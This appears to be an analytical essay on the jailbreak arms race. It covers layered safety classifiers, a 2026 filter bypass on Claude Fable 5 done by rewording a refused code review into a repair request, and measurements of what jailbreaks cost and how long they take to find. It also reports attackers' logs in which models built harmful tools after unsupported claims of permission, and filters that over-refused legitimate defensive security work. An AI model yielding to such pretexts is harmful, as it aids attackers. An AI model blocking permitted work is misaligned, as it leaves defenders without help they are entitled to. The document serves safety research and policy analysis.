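Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared such combinations more systematically. They collected 19 attacks and 15 defences that check the prompt, alter the prompt (for example by adding safety instructions) or check the answer. They gave similar attacks the same number of tries at 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as jailbroken if any try worked. After discarding defences that worsened ordinary answers too much, they tested the rest against five of the most effective attacks, then combined the best from each stage.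 No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations made the models much safer while barely reducing the quality of ordinary answers.

Their tests of models without added defences also show how unevenly developers' own training generalises. The role-play prompt DAN succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model, but on none to GPT-4o and 1% to Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded more often than DAN on the latter two models, at 7% and 5% respectively. An attack that disguised the request as a different task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude, although it was allowed 36 tries at each request, compared with five for DAN. Training had apparently made both models resistant to the well-known kind of attack but left them vulnerable to another.

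Luo and Han tested only attacks that fit in a single message. Their results are useful for choosing defences, but are weaker evidence about someone who studies a particular combination of defences and works on it over a long conversation.

The usual objection to layering filters is that each one takes time and computing power, and each one that can block a request by itself adds its own false positives.

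Developers reply that not every layer has to run on every request or be able to block it. If a first check uses c₁ compute per request and sends a share e of traffic to a second check that uses c₂, the average is c₁ + e × c₂. In Anthropic's third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on 10% of traffic, so the average was about 0.43 times what the large classifier uses. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, which lowers the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic reports the same saving. The probe also runs while Claude is writing, so users don't have to wait for a finished answer to be inspected.

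Running filters in a relay uses less computing power but gives up some protection. When three filters can each block a request, one can catch an attack that another misses. In a relay, the second check examines only what the first one flags, so it can't catch what the first one misses. Developers can compensate by setting the first check to flag requests readily, since its false alarms only use more computing power. Google limits wrong refusals in another way, accepting that more attacks will get through. When it set the threshold for its probes, it weighted the error rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

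### Fixing a bug and removing a class of bugs

Programmers have long faced a similar choice between narrow and broad repairs. A program written in C may let an attacker write data outside the part of memory meant for it. Fixing the faulty line removes one bug, but the program may contain hundreds more like it. Newer languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers had switched to such languages for new code.

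Another example is SQL injection, in which a website visitor types text that the site's database mistakes for a command. Programmers used to block suspicious characters, and attackers found others that worked. The lasting solution was to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can't act as a command whatever it contains.

AI has a partial equivalent for prompt injection. A language model reads its instructions and untrusted web pages as one stream of tokens, much as those databases did. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a system called CaMeL that separates the user's instructions from untrusted text. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, a second reads the untrusted text but can't take any action, and an ordinary program limits where data can go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test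 with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

This separation doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The nearest equivalent would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. Sharma and colleagues point out that trying to make a trained model forget material often leaves traces of it, and that removing material before training is inflexible because the developer must decide in advance what to leave out. Leaving material out can also remove useful abilities, as users of Stable Diffusion 2 complained. Identity checks avoid these problems by limiting who can ask for the material.

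Image recognition offers a discouraging precedent. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop tiny changes to a picture from making programs misclassify it. Peng and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, who says that thousands of papers have brought only "limited progress".

Software engineers can eliminate memory errors because they can define them exactly, and a machine can check whether a program writes outside its permitted memory. Anthropic's 2025 test included a similarly well-defined bug. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company discovered that its system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Programmers could fix that bug completely, but they have no comparable fix for a classifier that must distinguish a nurse's question about a poison from a murderer's, when both may type the same words.

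## When a legitimate request and a workaround look the same

A filter that reads only the question has to treat the nurse and the murderer alike when their requests are identical. The ratio s/q in the base-rate formula is then always 1, however well the developer trains the filter. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as the earlier conversation, the account's history or proof of who is asking.

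Software repair produces many requests of this kind. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. To secure a program, an engineer finds the mistake, corrects it and tests the correction. An attacker also has to find the mistake, and can learn from the other two steps. Anyone who compares the corrected program with the old one can find the mistake. A good test tries the attack to check that it now fails, so the same test may work as an exploit on an uncorrected copy. Having the code proves little about who is asking, since anyone can download the code of an open-source program.

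### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public and at first limited Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's filters were meant to keep the public from using that ability.

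Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It also gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin than in any earlier release, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. In an open letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), some security workers called the guardrails a "source of humor" on launch day.

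Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found that after Fable 5 had refused to review a piece of code for security problems, it would reveal the flaws if they asked it to fix the code. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett's (2026) report for Politico, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that officials had asked Amazon for its views. Officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

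The Commerce Department's export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, which stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

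On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, to a set of US organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Outside researchers got a new channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks, and Anthropic began setting up a team to monitor such channels around the clock. Not all of these commitments were concessions, since some extended work the company and the government were already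 doing together.

### The government's case and its critics

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. They told Cai and Haslett they had come to doubt that Fable 5's guardrails were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the company responded recklessly when officials raised their concerns. Worries about Chinese access to Mythos also contributed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). None of these statements explains what an attacker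 could have done with the bypass.

The officials still had some reason to worry on 11 June. Anthropic had warned for months about the hacking abilities of Mythos-class models, and had said at the launch of Fable 5 that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for it eventually. Two days after the launch, officials heard that a large technology company had bypassed the filters. They could not have known at once how little the bypass exposed. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the irony that Anthropic now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same things.

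Anthropic made that argument on the first night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, AI companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

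In its fuller account at the end of June, the company reported a more serious case in which Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic badly wanted its product back, so its test results need some independent support.

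Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that tested the repairs. These scripts may be what Anthropic called a demonstration of an exploit. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a script that tests a repair by trying the attack is also a small exploit.

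On 14 June Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, and 53 others published an open letter that nearly 150 people eventually signed. They conceded that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were "uniquely good", according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that they asked the government to lift the controls and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that the others had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much security workers wanted the models than of what the bypass could do. Stamos did offer some useful technical detail, telling Axios that Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in an operating system kernel on request and that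 only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a complete attack without human help.

Other critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after public arguments about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about whether national security was the real reason. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". That sounds more like a breakdown of trust than a technical emergency. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined its safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the earlier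 safeguards justified more than a brief pause.

### Whether the bypass was a workaround

Amazon's researchers asked for a security review, were refused, changed the request and learned where the flaws were. For them, the second request was a workaround, and because it depended on wording, it was also a jailbreak. The definition applies even though they were testing the filter and meant no harm.

An engineer might send the same second request because a program keeps crashing. That engineer has not worked around a safeguard, even if the answer is identical to the one Amazon received. A filter can sometimes detect an earlier refusal in the same conversation, but it can't detect why the person chose those words, and a user who has learned the better wording can start a new conversation with it.

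Moussouris denies that there was any bypass, because the researchers made a defensive request and got a defensive answer. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, although he thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. They are right if the classifiers were meant to block only attacks on computers, since nobody got one. But Anthropic set them to block more than that, and its own diagram lists searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests they stop. A rule that blocks more than harmful requests can be bypassed without causing harm, and that seems to have happened here.

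Anthropic classifies such cases by what the jailbreak obtains. A minor jailbreak gets an answer within the safety margin or, sometimes, in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic rates every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

The company patched it anyway. The new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't settle whether the behaviour can be meaningfully fixed. Anthropic admits that the patch made the model worse for defenders, because the new classifier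 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The current proposal has four criteria, and the June case's scores vary widely across them.

| Criterion | Question | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Very little, since weaker models gave the same results |
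| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few, as far as the report showed |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into an attack? | A simple request, but several manual steps afterwards |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone get hold of it? | Very easily, since the press described it within days |

A common scale might have reduced the officials' confusion, since the first two rows show why the case was not urgent. But all four criteria concern the attacker, and none measures how many legitimate requests a patch would block. Ordinary repair requests will tend to score high on the last two criteria because they are simple and widely known. A developer that used the scale alone could therefore block the requests that defenders need most.

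### What stricter filters do to legitimate users

Published rates of wrongful refusal look low, such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, but that figure doesn't cover the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5. In its account of the redeployment, Anthropic mentions an increase in that filter's false positives but gives no number.

An average over all users can hide severe problems for a few of them. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns software security, and a filter wrongly blocks half of those requests and nothing else. Its overall rate of wrongful refusal is only 0.05%, but it would block half of a security engineer's requests. To learn how a filter affects security workers, developers have to test it on security work.

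Requests that Fable 5's filters block go to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense" and that defenders now do some of it with a weaker model. However, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that the bypass helped attackers very little, and the patch hindered defenders very little, on tasks like those in Amazon's report. Both the danger from a bypass and the loss to defenders would be greater on harder problems, where Fable 5 is much better.

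The fallback may not feel minor to the user. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry blog post by a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a simple oversight that he could fix by changing one line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He writes that this had happened before, when he wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits against his service, and that the older model he was offered also resisted.

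His complaint is one person's experience, but it shows the difficulty. He says he can prove that he controls the product, but his request contained no proof. A criminal would also want to know whether a published exploit works on that service. He eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model on a European host, which demonstrated the flaw, helped him repair it and checked the repair.

This is displacement, as when AI Dungeon's players left for NovelAI. Anthropic lost the chance to watch the conversation, and the engineer moved to a model that would presumably have given an attacker the same help. Other users stay and reword their requests, as Anthropic's help page suggests. An engineer who learns that one phrasing fails and another works has good reason to keep using the second and to tell colleagues about it, perhaps without ever thinking of it as a workaround.

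Legitimate users who reword blocked requests also make attackers harder to spot. Suppose 10 attackers and 90 legitimate users reword a request after a block, so 10% of them are attackers. If a stricter filter leads another 900 legitimate users to do the same, the share falls to 1%. A company that investigates accounts for repeated rewording would then have to check ten times as many people to find the same number of attackers.

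### Checking who asks

Since the wording of a request alone can't separate the two groups, developers have begun to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users do security work with looser filters. In February 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users verify their identity. Information about users can also lead to tighter restrictions, as with GPT-6 Astra, which is stricter with flagged users.

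Restricted access goes further, because the developer offers the model only to people it has chosen, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. In late June, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" because of a government request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). However, OpenAI said that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

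When a developer checks who is asking instead of how the request is worded, a verified engineer can ask for an exploit test in plain language without hunting for a phrasing that passes. The developer can also accept more risk from each request, because bans are harder to evade. Fewer honest people then need workarounds, so a workaround becomes stronger evidence of misuse.

The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 had read the requirements for Anthropic's programme and rejected them. He would have had to give the company an identity document, give up any exemption from having his data stored, and wait several business days for an answer, which might still have been no. He thought this was absurd for somebody protecting his own service, and compared it to having to show a passport to buy a kitchen knife.

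Companies can apply before they have an emergency, so the delay matters most to people who discover the filter during one. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, and it admits that this has "real costs" with customers. In security work, the stored conversations may describe vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. A thief who broke in could use these to find targets, and could also steal copies of users' passports.

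Exclusion may be the most serious problem. Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, and that those most in need of AI's help will be more exposed as a result. A bank can have its security department fill in the forms, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no employer to vouch for the work, even if thousands of companies use the program. Developers could give such people a simpler way to apply, but this would also make it easier for impostors to gain access.

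Identity is also only a rough guide to intent. The export controls used nationality, which excluded Anthropic's own foreign staff but left American criminals eligible. Because Anthropic wasn't equipped to check users' nationality, a rule about foreigners became a ban on everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If many follow that advice, ordinary users will have to identify themselves for reasons unrelated to their requests.

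A verified user may also be dishonest, or careless with a password. Criminals who can't get past a filter may steal or buy an account that faces a weaker one, as the thief in Marx's example went after the person who held the codes.

### Restrictions that skilled people can evade

The critics' broadest argument is that restrictions that attackers can evade still bind everyone else. SC Media quotes the complaint that "defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Moussouris argues that during the suspension China kept using GPT-5.5 and other capable models, while American defenders lost their best tools. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". His claim is overstated, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout and Fable 5 later returned.

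Moussouris draws on two earlier cases. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered the urgent exchanges in which researchers warn companies about flaws. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

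The other case dates from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and software companies shipped weaker versions. The rule was later dropped, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old weak encryption, and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use it. Filters are easier to undo, because a developer can loosen one overnight for all its users. But both cases support her point that people who write such rules may not foresee how those rules will affect defenders.

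The critics' claim that Fable 5's abilities are widely available elsewhere is in tension with their claim that losing it seriously harms defence. If other models are just as good, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can, and if Fable 5 is much better, its filters are keeping something valuable from attackers too. Both claims can hold only if defenders are less free to switch than attackers. They often are, because an employer may forbid Chinese models or a contract may require an approved supplier, while criminals don't have to follow such rules.

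The argument also holds only if attackers are skilled enough to find another route. Some are, and the filter on Fable 5 will hardly slow a government's hackers. Others may give up when a chatbot refuses, as many of the visitors in the window-screen example did.

Whether a stricter filter does more good than harm therefore depends on which users give up. Suppose it stops eight unskilled attackers, each of whom would have done 100 units of harm, but also leads 500 engineers to each leave a vulnerability unrepaired. If attackers later exploit 1% of those vulnerabilities and do 100 units of harm each time, the filter prevents 800 units of harm and causes 500. If they exploit 2%, it causes 1,000, more than it prevents. The engineer with the one-line mistake would not be among the 500, because he found another model and finished the repair, but someone whose employer allowed only Claude might be.

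## Whether the cycle levels off or escalates

People who disagree about whether the safeguard cycle is levelling off or escalating are often measuring different things. A patch may double the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and a better model may then double what the expert can do with it. The number of attackers who give up can also change with each round.

### Five ways to measure the cycle

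The cycle levels off when later rounds bring smaller and smaller changes in the effort a workaround needs or the harm it does. It escalates when each round raises the effort or the harm on at least one side. The table applies these definitions to five measures.

| Measure | Levelling off | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a workaround | Each new model takes about as long to break as the last | Each new model takes much longer |
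| Price of finding one | The price settles | Attackers, or the developers who search first, pay more each round |
| Number of people who can do it | The number settles | Better tools let in more people each round |
| How long it lasts | Patches take about the same time each round | Both sides replace old methods faster and faster |
| Harm from each success | Harm stops growing | Each new model lets a successful attacker do more |

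Escalation is worrying when harm is growing, but other kinds of escalation can be welcome. If each new model took experts ten times as long to break as the last, attackers' effort would be escalating, and most people would be pleased.

The choice of scale can also make progress look as if it has stopped. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of hidden-instruction attacks that the company's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of less than four percentage points, and later models can gain at most another 0.21. But successful attacks fell 18-fold, from 377 to 21 in every 10,000.

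### How long experts need

The best-known figures on how long experts take to jailbreak a system come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about the misuse of biology. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours on the newer one, which required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference and expects that a novice would need far longer.

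AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so seven hours was enough to get nearly everything the safeguards were protecting.

Part of the 40-fold difference may come from a single patch. If the older system's developer had fixed the one known weakness, the expert might have needed hours for that system too. Two measurements can't show whether the cycle is levelling off, because it takes at least three to tell whether the increases are shrinking. Another 40-fold rise would bring the time to 280 hours, and one more to 11,200 hours, or over five years of full-time work, but two measurements are too few to support that projection.

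Newer results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak for its 2026 classifiers, but they worked under different rules. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced its automated search for universal jailbreaks, and when a program does the searching, an expert's hours no longer measure most of the effort.

The progress was also uneven. AISI could jailbreak the same model much faster when it asked about subjects other than biology, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some new systems. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and about five hours for others.

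More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. If so, the time experts need to break a model will keep rising only as long as developers keep working on safeguards, and it could fall if a developer releases a more capable model without stronger ones.

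### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI has tried to measure that effort. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke down jailbreak methods, most of them public, into 67 building blocks that a program could combine in over 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas, which covered weapons and cyberattacks.

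| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the experts chose.

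Tests of earlier models show that one round of the cycle can change little. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had also resisted every attack, so this test can't show whether their developers are still improving their safeguards. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in the other four areas.

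FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area. But in the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it works in even one area, and most of those found at random worked in only one. The figures are also estimates of what an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would spend, not market prices.

The $14,000 figure warrants the most caution. Even if one random combination in 2,000 worked, about 60% of tests of 1,000 combinations would find none that did. More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, such as AISI's automated search. A skilled attacker might therefore spend less than $14,000, or find a jailbreak that random combinations would never produce.

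An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If any of the four is good enough for the job, finding a jailbreak costs about $58, and making Claude ten times harder to break doesn't raise that cost. If only Claude Fable 5 is good enough, the cost depends on its own filters. According to the announcement, security across the industry depends on the least protected of the capable models an attacker can reach. A developer's extra spending on filters therefore matters most for abilities that less protected models don't have.

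### What ordinary users try

Experts and automated searches may be a poor guide to what most people do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2,224,629 real chatbot conversations from six public collections. About 90% came from two collections of general use. The rest included chats from two events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest conversations.

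Software scored each conversation for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored above a threshold, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave them 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

They then took a sample of about 104,000 conversations and compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, range of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta:

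δ = P(a jailbreak scores higher) − P(a jailbreak scores lower)

Each probability refers to one randomly chosen jailbreak and one randomly chosen ordinary conversation. A delta of 0 means no overall difference. The average across all comparisons was 0.016. The largest, 0.20, was for length, so a successful jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs.

In the one collection with useful dates, users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic over time. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at one level of complexity while developers keep improving, which contradicts the usual account of an endless arms race. They call this a "fragile equilibrium" because researchers might publish more sophisticated jailbreaks that anyone could copy.

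The main objection to the study concerns its method of identifying jailbreaks. A user who swears at a chatbot until it swears back counts as a successful jailbreaker, but someone who politely disguises a request for weapon instructions probably counts as an ordinary user, because nothing in the conversation sounds abusive. The study may therefore have put the most sophisticated jailbreaks in its comparison group.

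Text can also be simple but hard to find. A six-digit code is short, but guessing it may take hundreds of thousands of tries. A jailbreak could likewise be brief and readable but take weeks of work to find.

The evidence for a trend over time comes from one collection, and largely from one month. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as often in June 2023 as in March, so GPT-3.5 may have become more polite that June without becoming much harder to jailbreak.

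The study still gives some reason to think that ordinary users don't respond to each patch with a more elaborate workaround. Evidence from criminals bears on whether ordinary users can't do so or don't need to.

### What attackers' own logs contain

AI programming tools keep logs of prompts on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online, and they had mostly used closed models. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected the logs and described them in August in *Keep going bro, you've got this*.

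Talos found that the attacker usually claimed to have permission for the work and the model complied. The researchers saw this across several products, found no elaborate disguises, and concluded that safeguards had given little protection.

One person with little programming knowledge asked the model for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, saying it was for testing a home network. The model built a basic version. It began to object later, when the person seemed to be controlling nearly 2,000 Android televisions that belonged to others, and from then on the person had to argue with it over repairs and changes. Another user was preparing to send bulk email to millions of people. The model first called the plan close to phishing, then dropped its objections after the user made one unsupported claim about where the addresses had come from.

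Skill made more difference than the safeguards. Novices produced tools that worked badly, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks or finding new vulnerabilities. Many more people may therefore be able to get past a safeguard than to do serious damage afterwards.

Talos had good reason to be alarmed, but its logs don't measure how often safeguards work. Talos gives no count of attackers whom a model refused, and someone who gave up after a refusal would leave little to study. The sample also over-represents people careless enough to expose their files, and it includes researchers looking for vulnerabilities to report. All of it concerns software, where legitimate and harmful requests look most alike, whereas the strongest filters mainly cover biological and chemical weapons.

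Creo and colleagues agree with Talos that most people use simple methods, and find this reassuring because users seem to have reached a limit. But an attacker whose first excuse works has no reason to think of a better one. The limit that Creo and colleagues measured may reflect how little effort the safeguards required, in which case stronger safeguards could lead people to try harder.

### AI help and the harm from each success

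The case for escalation relies mainly on what an attacker who gets past the safeguards can now do. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models completed fewer than 9% of beginner-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. The institute has since reported that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. In another AISI study, people without scientific training who had both AI and the internet had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet.

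Jailbreaking a model used to make it noticeably worse at difficult work. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, however, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this loss shrank from an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

Total harm can therefore rise even when fewer attackers succeed, as in the window-screen example. Suppose better filters cut successful jailbreaks from 1,000 a year to 250, while better models raise the harm each one causes from 1 unit to 5. Total harm rises from 1,000 units a year to 1,250. A developer that reported only the 75% drop in successful jailbreaks would appear to be reducing harm.

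Attackers can also use AI to look for workarounds, which would let people with little expertise find jailbreaks that once took a specialist hours. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) applies a rule from computer security. Defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences, so they have to change that balance, usually with a large initial investment. According to the paper, attacks on language models were much easier to build than effective defences, but the paper predates most of the recent work on classifiers.

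Developers have since made investments of that kind. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a chip widely used for AI, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Assuming such a chip rents for $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release and to reproduce, fix and retest every jailbreak people reported.

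OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers too. In its own tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed against Astra and between two and three against Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. According to the system card, one set came from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it.

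The card also describes a harder test, in which an automated attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. The model passes only if it resists all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models here too, although OpenAI had not trained it on these attackers. This result is better evidence of broad improvement than the 91.5%, but it still comes from the developer's own test. Neither test includes the separate filters that users face.

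Retesting also affects how long a jailbreak lasts. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing so that old ones don't start working again. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of widely shared prompts to fail because developers patch them, so they rebuilt the methods from scratch. Exact wordings seem to stop working sooner than they used to, but the methods behind them still work on some models.

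Safeguards can also delay legitimate users. In July 2026 a cloud AI model refused to analyse evidence from a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which slowed the company's response. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls such delays a "safety penalty" and says that attackers avoid them by using models without restrictions. The delay is a real problem, although Cisco sells security products and its other post describes attackers who mostly got past the restrictions without switching to other models.

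### Open-weight models and the length of the delay

In one of the Talos logs, an attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which did what the attacker asked. No filter on a closed model can prevent this kind of switch. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of an open-weight model's training data can help, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

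AISI's report estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a gap that had narrowed over two years. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and open-weight models catch up in six months. A determined attacker can get the ability when the closed model's filters fail or when open-weight models catch up, whichever happens first. Filters that hold for two years therefore protect against this attacker no longer than filters that hold for six months.

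A six-month delay can still be useful. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. Suppose companies use a new model to find flaws in their software and repair 10% of the remaining ones each month. They will have repaired about 34% after four months, 47% after six and 57% after eight. A filter that only delays attackers could therefore leave them with roughly half as many flaws to exploit.

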